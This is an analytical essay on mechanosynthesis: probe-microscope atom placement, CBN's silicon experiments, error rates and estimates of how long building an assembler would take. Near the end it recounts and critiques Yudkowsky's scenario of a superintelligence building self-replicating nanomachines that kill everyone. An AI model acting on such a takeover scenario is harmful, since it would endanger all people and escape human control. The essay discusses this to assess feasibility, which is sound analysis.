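In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell out the company's initials. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre from a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. They worked at 4 K because xenon barely sticks to nickel and would have evaporated at room temperature.

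Objects that stick more strongly to the surface stay in place without such cooling. In 1996 Thomas Jung and colleagues pushed single molecules into position on copper at room temperature. Bulky side groups held each molecule firmly enough to stop it drifting but loosely enough for the tip to move it. Neither team made or broke a strong bond.

In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues rearranged strongly bonded atoms, also at room temperature (about 300 K). They pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current, against a layer of tin atoms on silicon. The atom at the end of the tip changed places with the atom below it, and by repeating this they wrote a pattern of silicon atoms into the tin. Of the older results, this one bears most directly on the argument about heat, because the tip swapped chosen atoms at room temperature by force alone.

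In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) admire Sugimoto's control but call the system "bespoke" because it depends on a lucky combination of chemistry and energy barriers that other materials don't share. Each exchange also leaves the tip in a usable state, which is rare. When images look poor, microscopists deliberately reshape the tip by pushing it into the surface, so an approach meant to deliver one atom can easily rearrange the tip too.

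Alonso Perez and colleagues laid down five single copper atoms in a row, but found that a clump usually follows the first atom. They had also tried and failed to put hydrogen atoms back onto bare silicon sites, which two other groups later did at about 5 K. One of their tips had moved single caesium atoms precisely, yet its end looked mangled under an electron microscope. Nobody could draw the atomic structure of a tip like that, and without the structure a designer can't calculate what the tip will do.

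### Moriarty's critique of the diamond tool

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham and a co-author of that review, had raised a similar problem in the mid-2000s. Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* summarises Moriarty's letter about Freitas's plan to place carbon on diamond. Freitas had designed a tool molecule, but a molecule needs a handle large enough for a microscope to hold.

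Freitas's main idea was to grow a diamond crystal shaped like an upside-down pyramid on each tool molecule. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would take that shape. Earlier experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules but hadn't produced upside-down pyramids. Freitas's alternative was to lower a broken microscope tip onto a tool molecule and let the tip's unused bonds attach to it. He had warned that this would leave the tool's position, angle and stiffness "poorly controlled". Moriarty agreed, and took "poorly controlled" to mean errors of at least an atom's width.

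Moriarty also complained more broadly that when he questioned a particular reaction in *Nanosystems*, Drexler replied that another would do if that one failed. Jones argued that every system researchers try and discard takes them further from a machine that can build almost anything. One reader objected that Moriarty had criticised Freitas's plan and not *Nanosystems*. Moriarty answered that *Nanosystems* lists tip-based work of this kind as a possible first stage.

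He still applauded Freitas for proposing something specific enough to test, and said he would try such an experiment himself if someone gave him a coherent plan for the basic steps. The team that eventually placed carbon mechanically did so without a handle, which avoided the handle problem. It also switched from diamond to silicon, the sort of substitution Drexler had in mind and Jones had warned about.

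### A microscope turned upside down

That team, at CBN Nano Technologies, leaves the tool molecules standing on a flat silicon surface and brings the workpiece to them. The workpiece is the tip of a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall, on a chip 3 millimetres square. Heating the pyramid at 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts it and leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top as the build site.

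In an ordinary tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip scans a broad surface. Here the tool molecule is sharper than the pyramid, so the current maps the pyramid's terrace as the terrace passes over the molecule. Each upright molecule produces a separate image of the same terrace. To change tools, the operator moves the chip to another molecule, and can use a fresh molecule to image what the last one did.

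The setup deals with the problem of the unknown tip by letting experimenters control how atoms are arranged on both sides of the gap (Thanabalasingam, 2026, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*). The team had first tried to shape flat silicon tips inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month per tip.

The usual tool molecule has a small, rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top. Three flexible legs attach the cage to the silicon surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the end until the operator removes it.

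The team has to pick out the molecules that land upright, which may be a minority. When the team scanned the surface with an ordinary sharp tip, most of the bumps were too short to be upright tools, so Moriarty's worry about poorly controlled attachment was reasonable. A nanoscale assembler with no microscope would need another way to reject bad tools.

### Success rates

An operation counts as successful only if it gave the intended result, except in the bare-silicon rows, which count the type of reaction. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, given the number of trials.

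| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 20 of 28 | 71% | 53–85% |
| Remove a second one across from it | 4.4 K | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% |
| Place a carbon pair on capped silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
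| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| Leave carbon on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% | 47–61% |
| Remove silicon with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Remove silicon with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

### Removing hydrogen

Eduardo Barrera and colleagues described the hydrogen experiment in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Each removal takes five steps.

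1. The operator images the hydrogen-capped build site with an intact tool and chooses an atom to remove.
2. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts knocks the iodine off the tool and exposes a very reactive carbon atom.
3. The uncapped tool shows rows of atoms but can't pick out the pairs within them, so the operator works out the target's position from the earlier image and corrects for any drift.
4. With the voltage at zero, the chip moves 0.2 nm towards the tool and back. The operator repeats this, going 0.05 nm deeper each time, until the hydrogen jumps across.
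5. A different, intact tool images the result.

In the team's calculations, the hydrogen atom releases about 2 eV by moving to the tool, but a barrier of about 1.2 eV stops it when the tool is 0.1 nm too far away. At 4.4 K, heat would carry the atom across within a second only if the barrier had fallen to about 0.01 eV. Moving the tool closer therefore has to remove nearly all of the barrier, although quantum tunnelling lets the atom cross slightly earlier. At room temperature, the atom would cross when the barrier was about 0.8 eV, before the tool got as close.

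The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, which is the success rate usually quoted for this experiment, but in 7 of those 27 it removed the wrong atom. In the remaining trial the tool broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. The second removal, which creates a pair of bare sites facing each other across a trough, took one atom in all 24 trials, but it was the wrong atom in three. At these rates, an operator would get the intended pair about 62% of the time.

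Some of these mistakes can be repaired. A bare site can shift to the other silicon atom in the same pair, and Barrera and colleagues found that they could move it back by scanning over it.

Thermal vibration is a very unlikely cause of the seven misses. Neighbouring hydrogen atoms on this surface are roughly 0.35 to 0.38 nm apart, so a tool must stray about 0.18 nm to be closer to the wrong one. For heat to cause that many misses at 4.4 K, the tool's stiffness would have to be about 0.005 newtons per metre, over a thousand times lower than the estimate for Drexler's slender tool. Poor aim is a more plausible cause, because the operator can't see individual pairs of atoms as the tool approaches. The scanner can move in steps much smaller than an atom, but the tool can still land on the wrong atom.

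### Adding carbon

Cowie and colleagues used voltage pulses to create a bare site on each side of a trough in hydrogen-capped silicon. They then brought an uncapped tool up to the trough with the voltage at zero. In their simulation, the end of the tool's carbon pair bonds to the silicon atom at one site as the tool approaches. As the tool withdraws, the pair detaches from the tool and leans over the trough, and its free end bonds to the silicon atom at the other site.

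By repeating this with fresh tools, they arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. They also used tools to extend pairs already on the surface into chains of four carbon atoms, which nobody had reported before. Another build sequence produced two such chains side by side. Multiplying the success rates for its four transfers gives a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake, not counting the preparation of the bare sites. The structures stayed unchanged at 4 K for as long as the team watched them, in some cases for weeks.

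The carbon pair usually transferred from the tool to the silicon, and a simulation that followed the atoms through the whole approach and withdrawal predicted this transfer. The team calculated that the pair's bond to the tool takes 5.20 eV to break, while its new bond to silicon takes 5.14 eV, so comparing bond strengths alone would have wrongly predicted that the carbon would stay on the tool. A designer therefore needs to simulate the motion as well as look up the bond strengths, especially when the energies are this close.

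Of the 351 attempts, 24 went wrong. In nine, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon, and 11 produced a one-off feature that the team couldn't explain. The other four included a lost silicon atom and a wrong structure that appeared more than once when the team tried to finish the second chain. In that structure, either the tool had bonded to the neighbouring chain or the new chain had bent over and bonded to its neighbour.

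That repeated error matters for larger objects because almost every site in a solid has close neighbours. The last step also had the lowest success rate, 84%. Biostasis takes this as a sign that yields fall as structures get more complicated. That is plausible, but the likely ranges in the table overlap, so the drop could be partly due to chance.

A flexible tool, one of the suspected causes of the stray hydrogen removals, can make errors even without thermal motion. A forming bond can pull with a force of about a nanonewton, and a sideways pull that strong would bend a tool with a stiffness of 6 N/m by 0.17 nm, almost far enough to bring it closer to the wrong atom than to the target. A stiffer tool would help, as would a path that approaches the target from the side away from its neighbours, but cooling would not.

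### Removing silicon

The same germanium tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. Blue and colleagues found that it left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The 54% counts carbon in any of three positions, so the rate for one particular structure was lower. At a 54% rate, five transfers in a row would all leave carbon only about 5% of the time, and the team found it hard to plan anything longer than about five operations.

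On hydrogen-capped silicon, by contrast, the tool pulled out a silicon atom only about once in 351 attempts.

In the redesigned tool, the carbon atom that replaced germanium holds the carbon pair about 0.27 eV more strongly. Blue and colleagues attribute the tool's perfect score to this substitution, but they also shortened its legs to give it fewer ways of attaching to the surface. Shorter legs probably make the tool stiffer too, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

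The perfect score also measures only which reaction took place. In some trials, a single approach dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface, where another tool had to collect it. Even so, the team removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to make an L-shaped pit at 77 K, so the method can produce a planned shape well above liquid-helium temperature.

Jones's warning about surfaces rearranging also applies here. When the team removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes paired up across the gap in a new position. Isolated vacancies flickered between several shapes at 4 K, though the microscope's current may have contributed. Similarly, when Alonso Perez and colleagues used force to tip tilted pairs of silicon atoms the other way at about 5 K, they could never flip one pair without also flipping a neighbour if they started from the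 surface's normal pattern. A build sequence therefore has to allow for how the surrounding atoms may rearrange after each step.

### Are the structures what they appear to be?

The experimenters identify these structures mainly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, which can be misleading. Alonso Perez and colleagues warn in their review that "the most misleading images are often those that directly confirm our expectations". They describe a well-known case in which force microscope images seemed to show hydrogen bonds as bright lines between molecules. Other researchers reproduced the lines with a model that left out the bonds' electrons. The lines appeared because the flexible molecule on the end of the tip bent sideways as it passed over the gaps. Another team found equally clear lines between atoms that had no bond.

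CBN also takes its pictures with molecules on flexible legs, but it has more evidence than a single picture. The tool's own images change in a characteristic way when it loses its carbon, and CBN checks the site with a second molecule. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) describes a separate chemical route to the carbon pair on silicon, starting from two simple gases, and Blue and colleagues saw the same three structures in both experiments.

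The four-carbon chain is less certain, since nobody has made it in another way. Its simulated image also contains a dark line that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute this difference to limited resolution, and calculated that the alternative structures they considered would be more than 2 eV less stable. The identification is probably right, but a force microscope image that resolved the individual atoms would make it much more certain.

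### Why the experiments are so cold

Vibration is only one reason to work near absolute zero. Some other reasons come from the size of the microscope or the choice of material, and not all of these would affect a nanoscale arm.

- **Drift.** A steel part one centimetre long grows by about 0.1 nm when it warms by a thousandth of a degree. Near 4 K, materials almost stop expanding and the temperature is easier to hold steady. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe a map of forces above a layer of molecules that took 29 hours to record at 5 K, with the microscope tracking an atom to cancel the remaining drift. A diamond arm 100 nm long would grow by only about 0.0001 nm for each whole degree, so it would hardly suffer from this problem.
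- **Wandering atoms.** To stay in place for about an hour, an atom needs an energy barrier of roughly 0.015 eV at 4.4 K, 0.25 eV at 77 K and 1 eV at room temperature. Some half-built structures that last for weeks in liquid helium might therefore rearrange within seconds on a warm surface. This would affect a nanoscale arm as much as a microscope, and the remedy is to choose structures with higher barriers.
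- **Contamination.** Almost every gas freezes onto walls at 4 K, which leaves a far better vacuum than pumps alone can provide. Operators can spend hours on a bare site that might last only about a quarter of an hour in an ordinary ultra-high vacuum at room temperature. A faster machine would need less time.
- **Competing reactions.** Cooling makes small energy differences more decisive. The extra 0.27 eV with which the redesigned tool holds its carbon pair equals about 41 kT at 77 K, but less than 11 kT at room temperature. A difference of 11 kT would still favour the right reaction by tens of thousands to one if all of it counted. That would be an excellent result in a laboratory and far short of what an assembler needs.

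The next table gives the chance that vibration alone brings a tool closer to a neighbouring hydrogen atom than to its target, assuming this happens once the tool is displaced by 0.18 nm.

| Stiffness of the tool | At 4.4 K | At 77 K | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 20% | 70% |
| 0.3 N/m | Effectively zero | 1% | 30% |
| 1 N/m | Effectively zero | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2% |
| 6 N/m | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

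Every tool in the table performs well at 4.4 K, so the experiments can't show whether CBN's tool is stiff enough for room temperature. The L-shaped pit made at 77 K is some evidence against the softest tool, which would probably have missed its target at least once in ten removals. But a tool of 0.3 N/m could have made the pit easily and still be useless at 300 K.

Silicon is also an easier target than diamond. Hydrogen atoms on a flat diamond face are only 0.25 nm apart, so a 6 N/m tool at room temperature would be closer to the wrong atom than to its target about one time in 100,000.

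### A large positioner and a small arm

CBN's pyramid is about 2,000 times as tall as Drexler's arm is long, and the chip it sits on probably weighs around ten milligrams, a hundred trillion times as much as the arm. The crystals that move a microscope's scanner are very stiff. If the whole positioner had a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, it would shake by only 0.0002 nm even at room temperature, so nearly all the vibration in these experiments must come from the tool molecule.

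By the earlier estimate, a slender tool accounts for about four-fifths of σ² in Drexler's machine and the arm for the rest. Running CBN's experiment at room temperature would therefore test most of the relevant vibration without building an arm. It wouldn't test the arm's joints, gears and bearings, which no experiment has yet tested.

The microscope's operators also look for an upright tool, aim using an image, and check the result with a second molecule, all of which the arm would have to do in some other way. Drexler's arm would find its target by counting turns of its drive shafts, without an image. Even with images, CBN's operators removed the wrong hydrogen atom in about a quarter of their first removals. A small arm would have less drift, but the workpiece's position would have to be known exactly, and any error in the assumed position would repeat at every site.

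The experiments also differ from an assembler in how they supply tools. Each CBN tool works once, after which the operator moves to a fresh molecule elsewhere on the surface. Removing the iodine caps required a voltage, as did preparing the bare sites for the carbon work, so only the transfers were purely mechanical. An assembler would have to recharge its tools or bring in new ones, and uncap each one inside the machine.

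### How far the results settle the argument

Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, in a biography of the CBN scientist Damian Allis, credits the company with "resolving a feasibility debate" that had lasted over three decades. CBN did resolve part of that debate. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that a machine would need too many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that an atom would stick to the finger carrying it. CBN's tools need only one reactive end because the surface holds the other atoms in place, and on capped silicon they released their carbon pairs in more than 90% of attempts. Biostasis reasonably concludes that, for these reactions, Smalley's objections turned out to be design problems.

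The experiments do not address most of Jones's objections. He never denied that a good microscope could do chemistry on one atom at a time, and the experiments contain no bearings, gears or pumps. The company has not built any diamond either. The experiments are also far less reliable than an assembler would need to be, with errors in several percent of carbon transfers compared with a target of one in a hundred million.

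All the inverted-microscope results come from CBN, which has filed patents on the work. CBN keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property, although academics can ask for more. The method needs specially made molecules and probe chips, so other laboratories can't easily repeat it. Independent results would be especially useful for the four-carbon chain.

Progress since June 2026 has been modest. The electron experiment with simple gases came out in July, but its molecules land at random, so the operator can't choose where the carbon goes. In September, Alonso Perez and colleagues reported building a compact triangle of three copper atoms by lowering atoms from a tip one at a time. When they pushed atoms along the surface instead, they always got a straight line. The lowering method worked only when they aimed slightly to one side of the atoms already there, which is another sign that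 the path of approach affects what gets built.

According to Biostasis, conference abstracts indicate that CBN will next try carbon groups that include hydrogen. Unlike a plain carbon pair, a pair with hydrogen on one end has two different ends, so the operator will have to control which way round it lands. Placing such groups is a step towards building hydrocarbons, and eventually diamond.

CBN has not reported placing carbon above 4 K or carrying out any of these reactions above 77 K. A useful next experiment would repeat the hydrogen removal at 77 K and then at 300 K with the same tool, and count how often it takes the wrong atom. Hydrogen-capped silicon is a suitable surface, since researchers have long used voltage to remove hydrogen from it at room temperature. If errors became much more common at 300 K, the increase would give an estimate of the tool's stiffness, which a designer could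 use in the calculations for a nanoscale arm. The team would have to correct for drift and work quickly enough to keep the site clean, and the uncapped tools might not survive long at the higher temperature. But the experiment needs only a few hundred trials to distinguish a tool stiffness of 1 N/m from 0.3 N/m, and it would be the first direct test of whether a molecular tool like this can hold still enough at room temperature.

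## Estimating how fast AI could build such machines

A test of 300 hydrogen removals, at ten minutes each, would take a microscope about two days. Drexler's minimal assembler has about 2 × 10⁷ atoms, so if each atom takes one operation, the build time is 2 × 10⁷ times the length of an operation. At ten minutes per operation, the same microscope would take centuries to build it.

| Time per operation | Where the figure comes from | Time to build the assembler |
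|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | Drexler's target of a million operations a second | 20 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | His minimal assembler, at 200 operations a second | 28 hours |
| 20 milliseconds | A voltage pulse that removes one hydrogen atom | 5 days |
| 4 seconds | One approach and retreat of a tool, without images | 2.5 years |
| 10 minutes | An operation with images before, during and after | 380 years |
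| 54 minutes | The same, with slower images | 2,000 years |

The ten minutes is an estimate based on the number of images in CBN's procedure. The hydrogen removal that *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* describes in most detail took seven images, including one after each of four approaches. At a minute and a half each, they take about ten minutes. Imaging can be much slower. Alonso Perez and colleagues mention a series of 62 force microscope images that took eight hours, or nearly eight minutes per image, though each image covered a far larger area than a build site.

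The reaction takes almost none of this time, so checking the work without taking a full image would save far more time than speeding up the reaction.

### Shortening the first build

At the 93% success rate for placing a single carbon pair, with ten minutes for each retry, retrying failed operations raises the estimate from 380 years to only about 410. Errors add more time indirectly, because the operator has to check every step. If errors were rarer, the operator could carry out a batch of operations between checks and discard any batch in which they found a mistake.

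| Error rate per operation | Best number of operations between checks | Average time per operation, including rebuilding | Time to build the assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13 | 128 seconds | 81 years |
| 0.1% | About 320 | 8 seconds | 5 years |
| 0.001% | About 3,800 | 4.3 seconds | 2.7 years |

These figures allow four seconds for each operation and just under ten minutes for each check. They also depend on the builder being able to discard a spoiled batch without losing anything else. This is a reasonable assumption for a machine made of small separate pieces, but less so for one grown as a single block, where later layers may bury a mistake.

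Extra microscopes would speed up the work only if they could build different pieces. The minimal assembler has about 100 moving parts, so a hundred microscopes could each make one part of about 200,000 atoms. At ten minutes an operation, each part would take 3.8 years. Someone would then have to join the parts, which would be difficult because they stick to whatever they touch.

The assumption of one operation per atom matters just as much. Chemists can make small, stiff cage molecules in bulk, so a builder could place ready-made blocks instead of atoms. With blocks of 100 atoms, a single microscope would need 200,000 operations and 3.8 years. Bigger blocks save time but limit the shapes a part can have. A reader commented on Soft Machines that Phoenix and Tihamer Toth-Fejel were pursuing a scheme of this kind, with cube-shaped molecules called silsesquioxanes as the blocks.

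A hundred microscopes placing 100-atom blocks, with an error rate of 0.1% and a check every 320 operations, would finish in under five hours. Nobody is close to meeting those conditions, and the five hours exclude the time needed to join the parts. Still, the 380-year estimate is based on one laboratory's present procedure, and a better procedure could cut most of that time.

The supply of tools is a more practical worry. Each CBN tool works only once, so building atom by atom would use up 20 million of them. If the tools are spaced about 100 nm apart to keep their images of the build site from overlapping, they would cover 0.2 square millimetres. One of the company's microscopes can scan an area of 10 by 7 micrometres, which would hold about 7,000 tools, so the chip would have to shift to a new area nearly 3,000 times.

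### After the first machine

An all-carbon assembler of this size would weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms. If each one copied itself in 28 hours, 61 doublings would turn it into a kilogram of assemblers in 71 days. If 18% of the copies were faulty, as at Drexler's target error rate, it would take 82 days. Open Philanthropy also lists a target from *Nanosystems* for production systems that double their own capital in under 10,000 seconds, which would reduce the wait to about a week. (The bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful, so even this is slow by biological standards.)

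These estimates leave out the supply of raw materials and the removal of heat. Even so, most of the time would pass before the first assembler worked, and research would take up much of that time.

### AI at the microscope

AI can already do some laboratory work of this kind. Operators of ordinary tunnelling microscopes have to keep reshaping the metal tip until it gives sharp images, and nobody can predict what a particular voltage pulse will do to it. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to general-purpose language models that could read the microscope's images and send it commands.

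A human expert first taught the system the procedure. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol then repaired a deliberately spoiled tip in 71 minutes at 4.5 K, with no human messages after the initial prompt. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 prepared a different tip in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip over long distances had jammed. The team had told the model about the jam, and it switched to shorter moves. During that run, the model applied the same pulse twice, first spoiling the tip and then sharpening it. A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, received the same prompt and failed.

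The models did worse when they had to diagnose a fault themselves. In one test, the team bent a tip without telling the model. The model detected odd spikes in the current, attributed them to a second point on the end of the tip, and stopped after running out of things to try. A human operator who took over couldn't get a fully sharp image either. When the motor first jammed, the model guessed that the tip had walked off the crystal and ordered longer moves. In another run, the model searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean area. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software couldn't do, and the model finished 29 minutes later.

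An undiagnosed jam would be a serious problem in a build that needed thousands of motor moves. The team raised the motor's drive voltage to free it, but 6,000 steps still moved the tip only 6.5 nm.

CBN needs less help with tips because a five-minute anneal gives it a clean, flat build site. Its operators still have to recognise images, correct for drift and choose where to approach, and software could take over much of this work. Blue and colleagues suggest using machine learning to sort the images that reveal a tool's state. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) uses simulation to analyse molecules and reactions without training examples of each one. It cites another 2026 system in which deep learning ran reactions autonomously, selecting individual bonds in a molecule with four bromine atoms.

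Some steps require manual work or new hardware. When CBN's operators mount a chip, it is usually tilted by up to a degree relative to the surface it faces. They can correct the tilt with spacers, but this is slow, and the company suggests adding motors.

Faster thinking does not speed up these physical steps. If they take up 70% of a project and AI makes everything else a thousand times faster, the whole project goes only 1.4 times faster. To do much better, the AI would need robots to handle samples, or a design that requires fewer experiments.

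### What a designer can settle without a laboratory

The number of experiments depends on how many of the open questions a designer can answer by calculation.

| Open question | How to settle it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| How far does heat move a given arm? | Calculation | Seconds |
| Does a whole arm stay aligned on a shaking base? | Simulation of 4 million atoms | About eight days per nanosecond on 80 graphics processors |
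| What does a tool leave behind? | Quantum-chemical simulation, then trials | Days or weeks per reaction, plus the trials |
| How stiff is a real tool at room temperature? | A few hundred trials | A few days |
| Is the error rate below 10⁻⁸? | 300 million trials | 5,700 years at ten minutes each, or five minutes at a million a second |
| How do friction, contamination and surface changes affect a complete machine? | Measurement | Unknown until someone can build the parts |

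AI has already changed the estimate in the second row, which uses the speed of Pedretti and Righi's machine-learned model with steps of half a femtosecond. A simulated nanosecond covers about five sways of Drexler's arm, enough to show whether its parts stay roughly in line. This would meet much of Jones's request for a simulation with a shaking mount, but someone would first have to work out where each atom in the arm goes.

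Simulations reliably predict a reaction's outcome when one outcome is strongly favoured. The calculated energies are commonly wrong by around 0.1 eV, which changes the odds between two outcomes by a factor of about 50 at room temperature. Cowie and colleagues compared two competing bonds that differed by less than 0.1 eV. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ requires a difference of at least 0.48 eV, so a cautious designer would use only reactions with a calculated difference of 0.6 eV or more.

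Measuring an error rate of 10⁻⁸ directly with a slow microscope would take too long. A quicker way to estimate it would be to aim the tool off target on purpose, so that errors become common enough to count, and then use the Boltzmann formula to calculate the rate for a well-aimed tool. Three hundred trials at each of five offsets would take about ten days. The method fails if the rare errors have a different cause from the ones counted, such as a tool that occasionally flips into a different shape.

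Tests of surface stability can also be quick, because heat speeds up ageing. For a barrier of 1.6 eV, ten years of ageing at 300 K takes about a minute at 400 K. Calculated barriers need such tests because an error of 0.1 eV means that a part expected to last ten years might last ten weeks.

Making something to test takes longer. A gear with 10,000 atoms would take ten weeks to build at ten minutes an atom, and one mistake could ruin it. Friction and contamination in a complete machine are even harder to test, because both depend on how its many parts interact. Simulations can narrow the range of likely answers, but they can't replace measurements.

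### How quickly could a superintelligence do it?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could get through all this quickly. In 2022 he described microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same time. He presented this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. In his scenario, the AI would start with machines made from biological molecules, which would then build stiffer ones. His earlier forecasts for the technology were too optimistic. In 1999 he guessed it would arrive by 2010.

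In 2023, the physicist who had corrected Yudkowsky about proteins estimated that building such machines would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it ever happened. AI would speed up calculations and some microscope work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Starting in 2008, his group spent ten months attempting mechanosynthesis on diamond and got only a few blurred images. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back.

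CBN's results have since made part of this pessimism out of date. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe, and that routinely picking up and dropping atoms was much harder than sliding them around. CBN now routinely places carbon pairs at chosen sites, and has dug a planned pit in silicon. The physicist's remark that placing a single carbon pair had proved too hard is also out of date, although CBN works on silicon, and diamond remains as difficult as before. In their 2026 review, Moriarty and his co-authors look about a decade ahead and ask how much AI can add to the operator's skill in controlling the probe.

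The physicist's point about working out what went wrong has held up better. Cheng and colleagues' models detected that something was wrong with the bent tip and the jammed motor, but couldn't identify either fault. A stronger model might do better, but it would still need a camera on the tip or a sensor to measure how far the motor had moved.

A defender of Yudkowsky's view argued that estimates should be based on how many times more research the problem needs than people have done so far, not on the current pace. The defender said a million superintelligences might do thousands or millions of times more research within a few years. Human workers could carry out their instructions, and an automated laboratory might take only a year or two to build. The defender guessed that the chance of some very powerful nanofactory was about 50%, but put only about 5% on its being made of diamondoid, Drexler's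 preferred material. The physicist put the chance for diamondoid between 0 and 10%. The two nearly agreed about diamondoid, and disagreed mainly about how much the need for experiments would slow work on other kinds of nanotechnology.

Older forecasts assumed that people would do the research. When Open Philanthropy interviewed researchers in about 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought that a well-funded and well-coordinated effort might produce a system with major risks or social effects within a decade. Moriarty, Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. The interviewees also thought that a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise a close observer unless the work was secret. That is less reassuring if AI does the research, because it might make many years' worth of progress in a few months.

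### Jones's missing route

Jones objects to Drexler's plan of using soft, water-based machines to build stiff, dry ones. On Soft Machines, he wrote that the two kinds need incompatible environments and design methods. He couldn't see how anyone would get from one to the other, though he said this was hard to judge without a concrete proposal. In the comments he called a 15-year timetable "simply not credible", and he was right, since that period ended without an assembler. He said that as a referee he would reject a $50 million development programme but offer $2 million for preliminary studies.

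CBN's work avoids this transition by starting with stiff structures in a vacuum, but it still includes a small crossing between environments. Chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary solvents, and the company then warms them to 39 °C in a vacuum so that they evaporate onto the silicon. This works because the molecules are small and have a stiff core. A protein machine would be much harder to transfer because it needs water to keep its shape and move.

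Jones's objection to Drexler's route therefore still holds, but it doesn't apply to the microscope route, because a microscope can place molecules precisely. The microscope's limitation is that it places them one at a time, whereas solution chemistry can make trillions at once without being able to hold each one in a chosen place. The most plausible compromise is to make the largest possible blocks in solution and use a microscope only to assemble them.

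### Does the physics set a minimum time?

The minimum build time set by physics is too short to matter. If Drexler's arm paused at each atom for 50 vibrations of 200 picoseconds each, it would place 2 × 10⁷ atoms in a fifth of a second. Heat and friction would force it to go slower, but his target of 20 seconds already allows a hundred times as long.

Physics sets no comparable minimum for research time, which depends on how many rounds of building and testing a design needs and how long each round takes. A hundred consecutive rounds of ten weeks each would take 19 years. If better blocks and faster checks cut each round to one day, they would take just over three months. No one knows whether a design would need ten rounds or ten thousand. An AI could reduce the number by making simulations more accurate and by choosing designs that still work if the simulations are somewhat wrong.

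A builder could also avoid some of the tests by designing the assembler to work only at 4 K, where vibration, contamination and atoms moving out of place would be much smaller problems. Making the machine larger is less attractive for a first attempt, because doubling every dimension multiplies the number of atoms by eight and lengthens the 380 years to about 3,000.

Running an assembler slowly reduces friction but also delays growth. At one operation a second, an assembler would take nearly eight months to copy itself. That would be fast enough to prove that the design works, but growing to a kilogram of assemblers would take almost 40 years.

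These options all suit a factory that supplies its own cold and vacuum. They are much less useful for the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which would have to work outdoors, copy themselves fast enough to spread, and keep air and water out of their interiors. A cold factory might be able to build such machines, but the AI would still need a design whose surfaces, bearings and seals work in warm, damp air.
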